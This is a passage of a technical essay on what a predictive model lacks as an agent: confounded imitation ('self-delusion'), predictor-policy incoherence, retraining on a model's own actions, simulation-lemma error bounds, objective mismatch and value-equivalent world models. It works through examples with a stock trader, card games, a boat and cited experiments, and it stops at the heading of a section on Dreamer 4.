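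Competence across many goals implies a world model, but in larger problems, having even a perfect model doesn't guarantee that finding a good policy takes a feasible amount of computation. Suppose an agent has the complete source code of an electronic lock that stores only a scrambled version of its 128-bit passcode. The agent can predict with certainty whether any given passcode will open the lock. But if the scrambling is good, the only known way to find the right one is to try up to about $10^{38}$ possibilities, so the agent can't open the lock in practice despite its perfect model.

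The lock example rules out any general theorem that turning a forecaster into an agent is easy. It doesn't show that this is usually difficult, because most real problems are not as hard as breaking a lock. The difficulty for a particular forecaster depends on how much search its tasks require.

The theorems about competent agents also don't cover probing. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, and their questions depend on its first move. A robot might know nothing about the button but press it twenty times to learn how it works before attempting anything important. Most people would call this robot capable, but it would fail the test with the two arms because it has to choose an arm before pressing the button. An agent can therefore be good at acquiring a model without containing one at the start.

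## Why predicting an actor differs from choosing an action

The shortest way to turn a forecaster into an agent is to have it predict what a capable actor would do next, and then do that. The agent doesn't need to search for a good action because the actor has already done so. If the forecaster's training data include the games of chess grandmasters, a developer can have it predict which move a grandmaster would make in a given position and then play that move. The program needs no planner and no explicit objective.

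Language models are the most familiar case of predicting actors, because people wrote most of their training text and writing is a kind of action. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) describes a model trained only to predict text as a *simulator*. The characters it produces can pursue goals, but the model does not have those goals and will continue a villain's plan as readily as a hero's. In principle, a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to its own. A better predictor is therefore not always a better actor, since the most accurate prediction of a weak chess player's move is a weak move. Conjecture also points out that the model never influences its own prompts during training. When it is used as an agent, it reads its own output at every step.

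Small experiments support the idea that one predictor can keep track of several actors. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) to predict two simple automata that respond to each other. The networks learned a separate belief state for each automaton, and a linear readout recovered both almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced one belief with another, the forecasts changed almost exactly as a different history would have changed them. Separate beliefs also take fewer numbers to store than a joint belief, 28 rather than 199 if each automaton has ten hidden states and one automaton has two possible actions. The automata had no goals, so the results are evidence about tracking actors and provide little evidence of how well the network would act.

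### Asking for a good outcome

The actors in a dataset usually vary in skill, so a developer has to prompt the model to predict what the successful ones would do. The *Decision Transformer*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows this. It trains on recorded games or robot runs and learns to predict sequences of states, actions and the return (total reward) still to come. To use it as an agent, the developer enters a high return and carries out the actions the model predicts.

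*Control as inference* is the general theory behind this method. It turns reward into a yes-or-no event, success, and then asks which actions are likely given success. With $p(a\mid s)$ for how often actors in the data take action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives the policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)=p(a\mid s,\text{success})\;\propto\;p(a\mid s)\;p(\text{success}\mid s,a).$$

A forecaster of whole sequences, outcomes included, can compute this without a separate planner.

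One weakness is that the forecaster can't distinguish skill from luck. Suppose one bet pays 10 in 5 percent of cases and nothing otherwise, while another always pays 9. Everyone in the data who received 10 took the first bet, so a model asked for a return of 10 will always take that bet.

Control as inference has a milder form of the same problem. It usually sets the probability of success to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, so a route that always has a cost of 2 succeeds with probability 0.14. A route with a cost of 0 half the time and 10 the other half succeeds with probability 0.50, so the policy favours it by 3.7 to 1 even though its average cost is 5. This is the risk-sensitive objective from the boat example with the sign of $\theta$ reversed, so it seeks variation instead of avoiding it. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, explain that conditioning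 on success also conditions the environment's randomness, which makes the forecasts too optimistic.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two other failures that can occur even when luck plays no part, and illustrates them with a stock trader and a card game.

### Observing an action and taking one

A stock is equally likely to rise or fall, and an expert trader has private information about which will happen. The expert buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. A forecaster learns from a log that records the trades and the profits but not the private information. It correctly learns that a profit follows whenever the expert buys.

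Now a developer lets the forecaster trade by carrying out its predictions of the expert's actions. It can't tell which way the stock will move, so it buys or sells with equal probability. After buying, it predicts a profit with certainty because every purchase in its data was profitable, but it loses money half the time.

The forecaster has computed $P(o\mid a)$, the probability of outcome $o$ in cases where someone was *observed* taking action $a$. The decision depends on $P(o\mid do(a))$, the probability of $o$ if someone *sets* the action from outside, regardless of the reasons that usually lead to it. Writing $\theta$ for the hidden direction of the stock,

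$$P(o\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid a)\,P(o\mid a,\theta),\qquad P(o\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(o\mid a,\theta).$$

The formulas differ only in the weight on each $\theta$. The expert's purchase proves that the stock is about to rise, so the first formula gives $1\times1+0\times0=1$. The second gives $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0=\tfrac12$ because the forecaster's own purchase gives no evidence about whether the stock will rise. Statisticians call $\theta$ a *confounder* because it influences both the expert's action and the outcome.

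*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem, which it calls *self-delusion*. It stresses that the correct formula depends on what causes what, which the log may not show. If the expert had no private information but traded in such large amounts that each purchase pushed the price up, the log would look the same. Yet buying really would guarantee a profit, at least for anyone trading in the same amounts.

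Control engineers avoid the problem by having the Kalman filter treat each push as an input, not as evidence about the boat's position. Ortega and colleagues say that control theory treats an action as an index that selects a probability distribution, not as a random event inside the model. This works for the boat because the engineer already knows what a push does. A world model also takes actions as inputs, but if a developer fits one to the trader's log, it will still predict that buying always pays.

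In the boat example, the harm from this mistake depends on the sensor. Suppose a forecaster has learned perfectly from the logs of a crew that could see the boat's exact position $x$ and always pushed by $-0.618x$, so that the position can be calculated from each logged push. A developer now lets the forecaster steer using only the sensor, by carrying out the likeliest push each minute. Each push is now based on a guess about the position, but the forecaster treats it as exact evidence of where the boat was, and so gives the next sensor reading too little weight. With the better sensor, the average cost is 2.285, which is 2 percent above the optimal 2.236. With the noisier sensor, it is 4.849, which is 34 percent above the optimal 3.618. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that delusions do little harm when observations reveal most of the hidden information.

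When observations are weak, a deluded agent can even learn the wrong lesson from failure. In another of their examples, an expert plays five slot machines and knows which one is best. The expert picks it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. The best machine pays out on 75 percent of plays and the others on 25 percent. Suppose a model that imitates the expert picks machine 3 and wins nothing. Compared with any other machine, the evidence that machine 3 is the best one changes by

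$$\underbrace{\frac{0.6}{0.1}}_{\text{the choice}}\times\underbrace{\frac{0.25}{0.75}}_{\text{the loss}}=2.$$

After the loss, the odds on machine 3 have doubled, and its probability has risen from 20 to 33 percent. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the choice no longer contributes a factor of 6, and the probability falls from 20 to 8 percent. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays with each method. The deluded model settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs, while the corrected model ended up favouring the best machine in all three.

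Choosing a goal is an intervention as well. If a developer conditions a model on a high return, the model infers whatever hidden facts would make a high return likely, and nothing has made those facts true. (Dreamer 4, an agent trained inside a world model, blocks information about its task from reaching its predictions of the environment.)

### Playing as if someone else will finish the game

The second failure can occur even when no facts about the environment are hidden. Suppose a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

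Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random, so each of the eight sequences is equally likely. Then

$$P(\text{diamond first and win})=\tfrac18,\qquad P(\text{heart first and win})=\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14,$$

$$P(\text{heart first}\mid\text{win})=\frac{1/4}{1/8+1/4}=\frac23.$$

A model conditioned on winning therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. This is a perfect forecast of how the winners in the data played, but it's poor play. If the model opens with a diamond, it always goes on to win, because the only winning continuation is two more diamonds. But random players won only a quarter of their games after a diamond and half after a heart, and the model's choice of opening reflects their results instead of its own. Its overall chance of winning is

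$$\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac23.$$

Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The confounder is the player's identity, since an opening diamond is mostly evidence of a random player who will soon make a mistake. As Karwowski and Douglas describe the mismatch, the model finds the action that is best if the players in the data make all the later choices, but an agent needs the action that is best if it will make those choices itself.

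Including skilled players in the data helps, but a few are not enough. If 5 percent of the players always choose three diamonds and the rest play at random, the model opens with a diamond 42 percent of the time. If half the players are skilled, it does so 82 percent of the time. A prompt that tells the model it is watching a skilled player would have a similar effect, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why language models need careful prompting.

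### More data against retraining

Both forecasters already predict their data accurately, so more data of the same kind can't correct them. With 1,000 winning games, the estimated chance of an opening heart is 0.667, with a standard error of 0.015. With a million, the standard error falls to 0.0005, but the estimate is still 0.667. Likewise, a longer log of the expert's trades only adds purchases followed by profits.

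When the forecaster trades on a guess, its purchases are unrelated to the direction of the stock, so half of them make a profit. In a log of these trades, $P(o\mid a)$ now equals $P(o\mid do(a))$, so a model retrained on the log learns the right probability. To retrain it, the developer needs only the results of the trades, not the expert's private information. The retrained model still lacks that information, so it profits only half the time, but it no longer predicts a profit every time.

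In the card game, retraining also improves the play. The developer lets the conditioned model play, refits it to its own games, conditions on winning again and repeats. Each round multiplies the probability of an opening card by its current chance of winning and then rescales:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a)\,P_k(\text{win}\mid a).$$

| Player | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
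|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 0.33 | 0.667 |
| After 1 round of retraining | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.67 | 0.833 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.80 | 0.900 |
| After 4 rounds | 0.89 | 0.944 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy in any finite, fully observed environment with a fixed number of steps and a success-or-failure reward at the end. The proof requires that the players in the original data took every action at least occasionally in every state, because an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Convergence can be slow. If two actions start equally likely and succeed 50 and 51 percent of the time, the better one takes about 230 rounds to reach a probability of 99 percent. Karwowski and Douglas add that no round lowers the expected return, even when the environment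 is random.

They also prove that when actions have predictable effects, extra computation can replace retraining. In the card game, a developer could ask the original model for a sequence of cards that would win in two separate plays. The model would then open with a diamond half the time, as it does after one round of retraining. A planner could do better by searching all eight sequences, because the original model's predictions already imply that three diamonds always win. Incoherence is therefore largely a lack of planning. Delusion is harder to remove, because more computation on the trader's log cannot reveal how often a blind purchase makes a profit.

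Ortega and colleagues propose another remedy for delusions, which needs an expert during training. The model acts, and at each step an expert who can see the hidden information shows what they would have done. Training rewards the model for giving the expert's action a high probability, while the model's own action determines what happens next. The model then learns to treat its past actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues describe learning this from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem. Once the model picks an action that differs from the recording, the recording doesn't contain what would have followed. Another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because it may come from a situation with different hidden facts.

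### Two small experiments

Douglas and colleagues tested both failures on small transformers conditioned on success. In the first test, the model tried to open a padlock by flipping 15 switches one at a time. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed at random. The training data came from experts who knew the whole code. The model learned the ten fixed settings and had to guess the other five, but after guessing, it predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts.

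The researchers measured this overconfidence by the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the true probability. The divergence was 1.386, the same as for a model that is certain of something with a true probability of 25 percent. After retraining on the model's own attempts, it fell to 0.177, but the model's success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. This matches the theory, since retraining can't reveal a random code, and flipping five unknown switches in turn tries only 6 of the 32 combinations, or 19 percent. A model trained on random play without expert data opened the lock in only 0.05 percent of games.

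The second test was noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against an opponent who moved at random. The model learned to predict all 255,168 possible games and was then retrained twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw ½.

| Model conditioned on winning | Score going first | Score going second |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 |
| After 1 round | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 |

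The model went first in every retraining game, but its play improved whether it went first or second. Most of the gain came in the first round of retraining, and the final scores were still well short of perfect play. Measured incoherence fell in the first round and rose in the second, ending above its starting value for games in which the model went first. This rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decrease only in the limit, but the experiment is better evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by removing incoherence.

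Karwowski and Douglas later computed incoherence exactly in 140 small random environments. Over four rounds of retraining from random play, lower incoherence correlated with higher returns within each environment (0.98 on average). Retraining drives both, so the correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

### Do language models have these failures?

Every word a language model writes becomes part of its input, so delusions could arise within a single answer. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. Its input then names Maxwell as the author. In its training data, people who named a paper's author usually knew who it was, so the model may predict later words as if the guess were correct.

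In the closest test so far, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had language models write long factual answers and checked each claim by web search. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 29 percent of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50 percent of those that followed an unsupported one. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the figures were 74 and about 80 percent. One fabrication therefore raises the risk of another, and does so more in the larger model. The larger model still fabricates less in both cases, so the paper's summary that bigger models are "less reliable" is misleading.

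Fabrications would also cluster on difficult topics, even without delusion. To limit this effect, Chakrabarti counted only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In another experiment, a stronger model monitored the writing and steered it away from words on which the two models disagreed unusually sharply. This reduced later fabrications by 35 to 74 percent. The method kept the average disagreement between the models the same, but the stronger model's knowledge could still explain some of the improvement. A cleaner test would present the same false claim once as the model's own words and once as someone else's, and compare what the model writes next.

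All the models in this study had gone through *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, so ordinary post-training doesn't remove the effect. They had at most 32 billion parameters and ran without step-by-step reasoning, even if they supported it. Larger reasoning models, which can check a guess before relying on it, may do better.

Post-training teaches models to recognise their own writing, which they would need to do before they could treat it as an intervention. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five post-trained models their own answers and each other's to read. Each model predicted the next word most confidently when reading its own text. The one base model they tested, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, showed no such difference. In checkpoints of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, the effect first appeared after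 training on example answers, but only for text marked as the assistant's. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text without that label, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

It's unclear whether this recognition reduces delusions. If a model discounts its own guesses, reading them should not make it more confident about the world. But Asvin G. and Lindsey measured confidence about the next word, and a model can reasonably be sure of what it is about to say. They also found that post-trained models settle on a topic before writing the first word, for instance when asked to think of a food, while base models keep many possibilities open. Choosing each word to fit a plan for the rest could help reduce incoherence, though nobody seems to have measured incoherence in a language model directly.

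Reinforcement learning after pretraining retrains the model on its own actions, so in theory it should weaken both failures. For delusions, this depends on whether the reward reflects the truth of the guess. A test that runs the model's code provides real outcomes, but a human rater who doesn't know who wrote the paper can't correct the guess about Maxwell.

How much incoherence remains after training depends on how far training moves the model from its original predictions. Developers often add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for such changes. If each complete answer counts as one action, the best policy under this penalty is proportional to $p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. In the card game, with the logarithm of the chance of winning as the reward, $\beta=1$ gives exactly the original conditioned model, which opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. With $\beta=0.2$, the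 best policy opens with a heart 11 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave some incoherence even when it runs to completion.

The same training can also make a model worse at forecasting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained with human feedback predict ordinary text less accurately than the base models they came from, and that further training on prediction did not fully restore their accuracy. A developer who wants both a good forecaster and a good agent may need two versions of the model.

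### What this costs separability

A developer can turn a passive forecaster into an agent without collecting new data if the records include everything that influenced both the actors' choices and the outcomes. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) formalises any such influence that the imitator can't observe as a confounder. But recording more doesn't always help. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a driving system that can see the car's brake indicator. Human drivers who are already braking usually keep braking, so the system may learn to brake in response to the light and ignore the road.

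Randomised actions also solve the problem if the log marks them. If the trader had decided one trade in ten by tossing a coin, the marked trades would show that a blind purchase makes money half the time. Without the marks, the forecaster would learn that purchases make money 95 percent of the time. The random pushes a crew uses to learn its engine's strength are unconfounded for the same reason.

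If neither kind of record exists, the forecaster has to act and observe the results. This can take little data for a single question, since 100 blind trades are enough to estimate the chance of profit to within about 5 percentage points. But the agent needs such data for every kind of situation in which the original actors knew something it doesn't. The padlock experiment shows that passive data can teach most of the task first, but it doesn't show that the correction takes little training, because retraining took as many updates as the original training. Developers can therefore do most of the predictor's training before anyone chooses an objective, but if the data are confounded, they can't finish it until the predictor has acted.

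## Which prediction errors matter for control

Even a world model trained on unconfounded data will be slightly wrong about what some actions do. If small errors always did little harm, a developer could train one accurate model and give it to a planner with any objective. The basic theory partly supports the idea that small errors do little harm.

### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* bounds the difference between a policy's expected total reward in a world model and in the real environment. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh (2002).

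Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. The planner then in effect looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Suppose also that the model knows the rewards but, in any state and for any action, assigns up to a share $p$ of the probability to the wrong next states. The two totals then differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

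The bound grows with the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon has more steps at which the model can err, and each error can affect more of the predicted reward.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is far too pessimistic for long horizons, and prove the best possible bound:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

Their worst case is like a machine that earns 1 per step and never breaks, with a model that expects it to break for good with probability $p$ at every step. If $p$ is 1 percent, the figures are:

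| Horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ | True total | Model's total | Actual error | Original bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 9,990 |

At a horizon of 1,000, the original bound is ten times the largest possible total because it counts the same misplaced probability again at every step.

Planning can lose up to twice this error, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue another. Suppose one machine never breaks, another breaks with probability 2 percent per step, and the model predicts 1 percent for both. The model then rates the machines equally, but over 100 steps a planner that picks the second gets 33.6 instead of 100.

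The lemma also has an exact form, which Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses to explain which errors count. With $P$ for the true probabilities, $\hat P$ for the model's, and $\hat V(s')$ for the total reward the model expects from state $s'$ onwards, the difference between the totals is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s,a}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s')\Big].$$

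The average covers the states and actions that the policy reaches. For the machine at a horizon of 100, this gives $99\times0.01\times50.25$, or 49.7. An error doesn't affect the estimate for a policy if the policy never reaches the state where the error occurs, or if the error only shifts probability between next states with the same expected reward. But a planner compares many policies, so it also needs reasonable estimates for the ones it rejects.

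The lemma assumes that the model's probabilities are nearly right. Jiang points out that developers of large neural world models often train them to output a single next state, and measure the error as a distance, for example between two images. A small distance doesn't guarantee a small error in expected reward. Two images of a ball at the edge of a cliff may differ by a few pixels even though the ball is about to fall in only one of them. Distance is a suitable measure if nearby states have similar expected rewards, as they do in linear control.

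### Why linear control forgives small errors

In linear-quadratic control, the loss from using a wrong model shrinks with the square of the model's error. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, by Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), proves this both for controllers that see the full state and for those that must estimate it with a filter.

The boat shows why. If the crew can see its position and pushes by $-Kx$ instead of the optimal $-Lx$, the average cost rises by

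$$(S+1)(K-L)^2\,\mathbb E[x^2].$$

The best gain is at the bottom of a smooth cost curve, so a small error in the gain barely raises the cost. A crew that overestimates its engine's strength by 10 percent uses a gain of 0.591 instead of 0.618, and its cost rises by 0.14 percent. An overestimate of 20 percent raises the cost by 0.54 percent, about four times as much. Even if the crew believes its engine is twice as strong as it is, the cost rises by only 10 percent.

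The error of an estimated model usually shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ data points, so the loss shrinks as $1/N$. Ten times as much data cuts the loss to about a tenth.

This guarantee holds only below a certain error, which depends on the system. Suppose a boat's displacement grows by 10 percent a minute without control, the crew's model leaves this out, and the cost function has a weight of 110 on $u^2$. Certainty equivalence gives a gain of 1/11, which is too weak to stabilize the boat. The displacement still grows by 0.9 percent a minute, and the average cost increases without bound. The correct model would give a gain of 0.223 and an average cost of about 28. Mania, Tu and Recht note that a robust controller, which is designed to allow for model errors, remains stable under larger errors. But its guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to the error, so certainty equivalence does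 better once the model is good enough. Their result is compatible with Doyle's proof that optimal designs have no guaranteed stability margins, because the bound in their result depends on the particular system.

### Nonlinear systems with hidden states

Outside linear control, certainty equivalence has a weaker guarantee. Bozkurt and colleagues study a certainty-equivalent controller that can use any estimate of the hidden state. They assume that nearby states have similar costs and lead to similar next states. Let $r$ be the largest average distance between the estimate and the true state after any history. Over $T$ steps, the controller's excess cost is at most

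$$2r\Big[L_c+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big((1+L_P)\,L_V(t+1)+L_c\big)\Big],$$

where $L_c$, $L_P$ and $L_V(t)$ are the most that moving the state by one unit can change the immediate cost, the next state and the cost-to-go at time $t$.

Suppose the boat's cost is its distance from the line, up to some maximum. Then $L_c$ and $L_P$ are both 1, and the bound is $2rT^2$. With a sensor accurate to a centimetre, the distances added up over ten minutes exceed the optimum by at most 2 metres. If 5 percent of readings could be off by as much as a metre, the bound would rise to 11.9 metres, mostly because of those readings. If differences in position could double every minute, the bound for the one-centimetre sensor would be about 61 metres.

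The actual loss can be much smaller than these bounds suggest. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, certainty equivalence loses nothing however noisy the sensor is.

The theorem also covers model errors, because unknown parameters can be treated as part of the hidden state. Bozkurt and colleagues show that the loss then depends on how quickly the parameter estimates improve. But $r$ is a worst case over all histories, including those in which the controller learns nothing. The bound therefore never becomes small in the earlier ten-step problem with an unknown gain, where the certainty-equivalent controller always chooses zero.

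### Objective mismatch

All these guarantees need errors to be small in the worst case, or at least in the states the policy visits, but ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between training a model for likelihood and using it to earn reward.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" reports on 1,000 models of a cart that has to balance a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that assigned higher likelihood to data from expert runs tended to earn more reward. On data that covered the full range of states, there was no clear trend between likelihood and reward.

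They also started with a model that let a planner earn a reward of 176 at balancing the pole. They then searched for a way to lower the reward without making the model less accurate, changing only its last layer, which contains about 1 percent of its parameters. With the altered model, the planner earned 98, although the model assigned slightly higher likelihood to held-out data than before. This is evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee good control, but because it took a deliberate search, it isn't evidence that ordinary training often produces such models.

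Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, give an example in which ordinary training does go wrong. An agent has to choose between two programs, one of which succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. Each run produces a log with one entry for success and ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries. The irrelevant entries are "yes" 10 percent of the time for the better program and 90 percent for the worse one. Suppose the model is so simple that it has to use a single probability for all 11 entries of a program's log. The most accurate choices are then

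$$\frac{0.8+10\times0.1}{11}\approx0.16\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.3+10\times0.9}{11}\approx0.85,$$

so the agent always picks the worse program. The same simple model would make the right choice if it trained on the success entry alone. So would a model that could give success its own probability. Objective mismatch matters most when a model can't get everything right and training decides which errors remain.

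### Planners look for the model's mistakes

A planner can make this worse by searching for the plan that looks best in the model, because the model often overrates that plan. Suppose one plan is worth 2, all others are worth 0, and the model's estimate of each plan has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that compares 10 plans picks the good one about two-thirds of the time, but one that compares 1,000 picks it only about 12 percent of the time. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but a wider search finds more plans that the model overrates.

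Testing the predictor by itself won't reveal this problem. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of automated vehicles, whose developers typically build the module that forecasts other vehicles' movements separately from the controller. Even if each part passes its own tests, the combined system can fail.

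One remedy is to make the planner avoid plans that rely on doubtful predictions. Some methods penalize plans where the model is uncertain. Others train the model to fit the data but to predict poor outcomes where there is no data. Wei and colleagues report that a method of the second type, by Rigter and colleagues, had the best overall results of those compared on four simulated robot tasks.

In principle, ordinary one-step prediction is the right way to train a model if the planner also accounts for the other models that remain possible. Such a planner would assign a lower expected return to a plan that looks good under only one of them. Wei and colleagues make this point too, but add that maintaining a belief over the possible models is generally intractable. Planners therefore exploit model errors partly because they rely on certainty equivalence, treating one estimated model as the truth.

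### A test on latent world models

The most direct recent test is *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026). It uses a type of world model called a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which predicts the next *latent*, a list of numbers summarising the next image, instead of the image itself. Each model learns its own latents, so the size of its prediction error has no fixed physical meaning.

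Cheung and He therefore trained a decoder to read physical quantities, such as an object's position, from the latents of real images. They then froze the decoder, applied it to predicted latents, and measured the one-step error as the average squared difference between the decoded and true values. They took published models with 15 million parameters and trained them for five more epochs (passes through the training data), with three runs for each environment. A planner then used each model to try to reach 50 goals, with three random seeds. The environments were PushT, where the agent pushes a block on a flat surface; TwoRoom, where it moves between rooms through a doorway; and OGBench-Cube, a three-dimensional manipulation task.

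In PushT, they tested the model after every epoch. The last column covers attempts that began with the block where training data were sparse.

| Extra epochs | Change in one-step error | Planning success | Success where data were sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
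| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch cut the error by 32 percent and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. After that, the error kept falling in every run, but planning success hardly changed. Across fifteen saved models, from epochs 1 to 5 of the three runs, the correlation between one-step error and planning success was −0.010. Planning success still had room to rise, because attempts that began where data were sparse failed more than a tenth of the time.

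This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. If planning had kept improving as much per unit of error reduction as it did in the first epoch, the later epochs would have added only about 1 to 1.5 points. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation on 50 goals can't resolve differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points. Averaging over runs and seeds helps, but probably not enough to distinguish an improvement that small from none.

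The TwoRoom result is more convincing because the change in accuracy was large. Extra training cut the squared error by 93 percent, so the typical error in position fell from roughly 10 percent of the spread in positions to under 3 percent. Planning success changed by −0.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4.2 to +3.1. The original model failed on about 15 percent of attempts, so there was room for improvement. Either its predictions were already accurate enough for the planner, or something other than one-step error caused the failures.

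The OGBench-Cube results provide little evidence about which prediction errors matter for control. The model predicted the next state less accurately than a rule that assumes everything keeps moving at the same speed, and the decoder accounted for nearly all the measured error. With the same model, planning success ranged from 58 to 84 percent depending on the random seed.

Cheung and He also tried focusing training where the model did worst. In PushT, they increased the share of training examples with sparsely covered positions from 27 to 44 percent, but found no clear improvement in planning there. They tested only one small architecture and one planner, and measured only one-step errors, although the planner relies on predictions many steps ahead. Their results are a good reason not to choose between models by one-step error alone, but a model with lower error over many steps might still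 plan better.

### Training models only on what affects value

Some researchers respond by training the model to get right only what the decision depends on. A model $\hat P$ has *value equivalence* for a function $V$, such as the expected future reward under some policy, if for every state and action

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')].$$

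Wei and colleagues trace the approach to Farahmand and colleagues, who proposed a training loss of this kind in 2017, and Grimm and colleagues, who defined value equivalence for sets of policies and functions in 2020.

Training a model to reduce the prediction errors that matter for control helps most when the model is too small to predict everything or when the observations contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Wei and colleagues describe one such method that reached much the same solutions as ordinary training when the networks were large, but did better when the networks were smaller or distractions were added.

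Lee and colleagues go further and skip the prediction of outcomes. Their system, ForeCritic, reads two machine-learning programs and estimates which will score higher. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of programs that had already been run. It then picked the better program in 79.4 percent of new pairs, compared with 53 to 62 percent for general-purpose language models. The general-purpose models did not train on those 5,000 pairs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of skipping outcome prediction. A fairer test would train a second model to predict the full results of the same pairs.

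A loss based only on rewards can also favour a wrong model. Jiang gives a counterexample for the loss popularised by MuZero, a game-playing system. It can be pictured as a robot choosing between two gates. One gate is open, with equal chances for each, and a lamp shows which. The open gate earns 1 and the closed one 0, so a robot that looks at the lamp always earns 1. The training data come from a robot that picked gates at random. The loss replays those choices in the model and compares the model's rewards with the real ones. The true model selects the open gate at random, so its reward is wrong half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. A false model in which every gate always earns 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. Because the false model gives both gates the same reward, a planner that uses it has no reason to look at the lamp.

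Even if the training works, the model may be useless for a new goal. Suppose the boat's crew wants only to stay near the line, and its model predicts the mirror image of the boat's next position, so that 3 metres to the right becomes 3 metres to the left. Only the distance from the line matters for this goal, so the model is perfectly value-equivalent, and the planner chooses the optimal push every time. But if the crew then wants to hold the boat ten metres to the right, the planner using the same model makes the boat settle about 4.5 metres to the left.

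This weakens one kind of separability, the ability to train the predictor before anyone chooses the objective. The belief state is still sufficient for choosing actions, but the developer needs to know the objective to decide what the model should learn. A sufficiently accurate model of everything would avoid this restriction, but it would use data and capacity on details that may never matter.

Training for many objectives is a compromise. Training the boat's model to predict costs for both goals already rules out the mirror image. Wei and colleagues explain that adding more policies and value functions leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. They also report that Hansen and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks, partly to predict rewards and values, and that fine-tuning it on new tasks gave almost twice the performance of training from scratch. Hansen and colleagues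 did not examine the model's accuracy, and Wei and colleagues say it is an open question how much accuracy such transfer requires.

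## Reinforcement learning and planning inside world models

Developers have built many agents around learned world models. To do so, they had to supply some mix of action labels, rewards, further training and time in the real environment. They usually reported how much they supplied, so each agent gives a rough measure of what a predictor lacks for control.

### Dreamer 4: practising inside a video predictor

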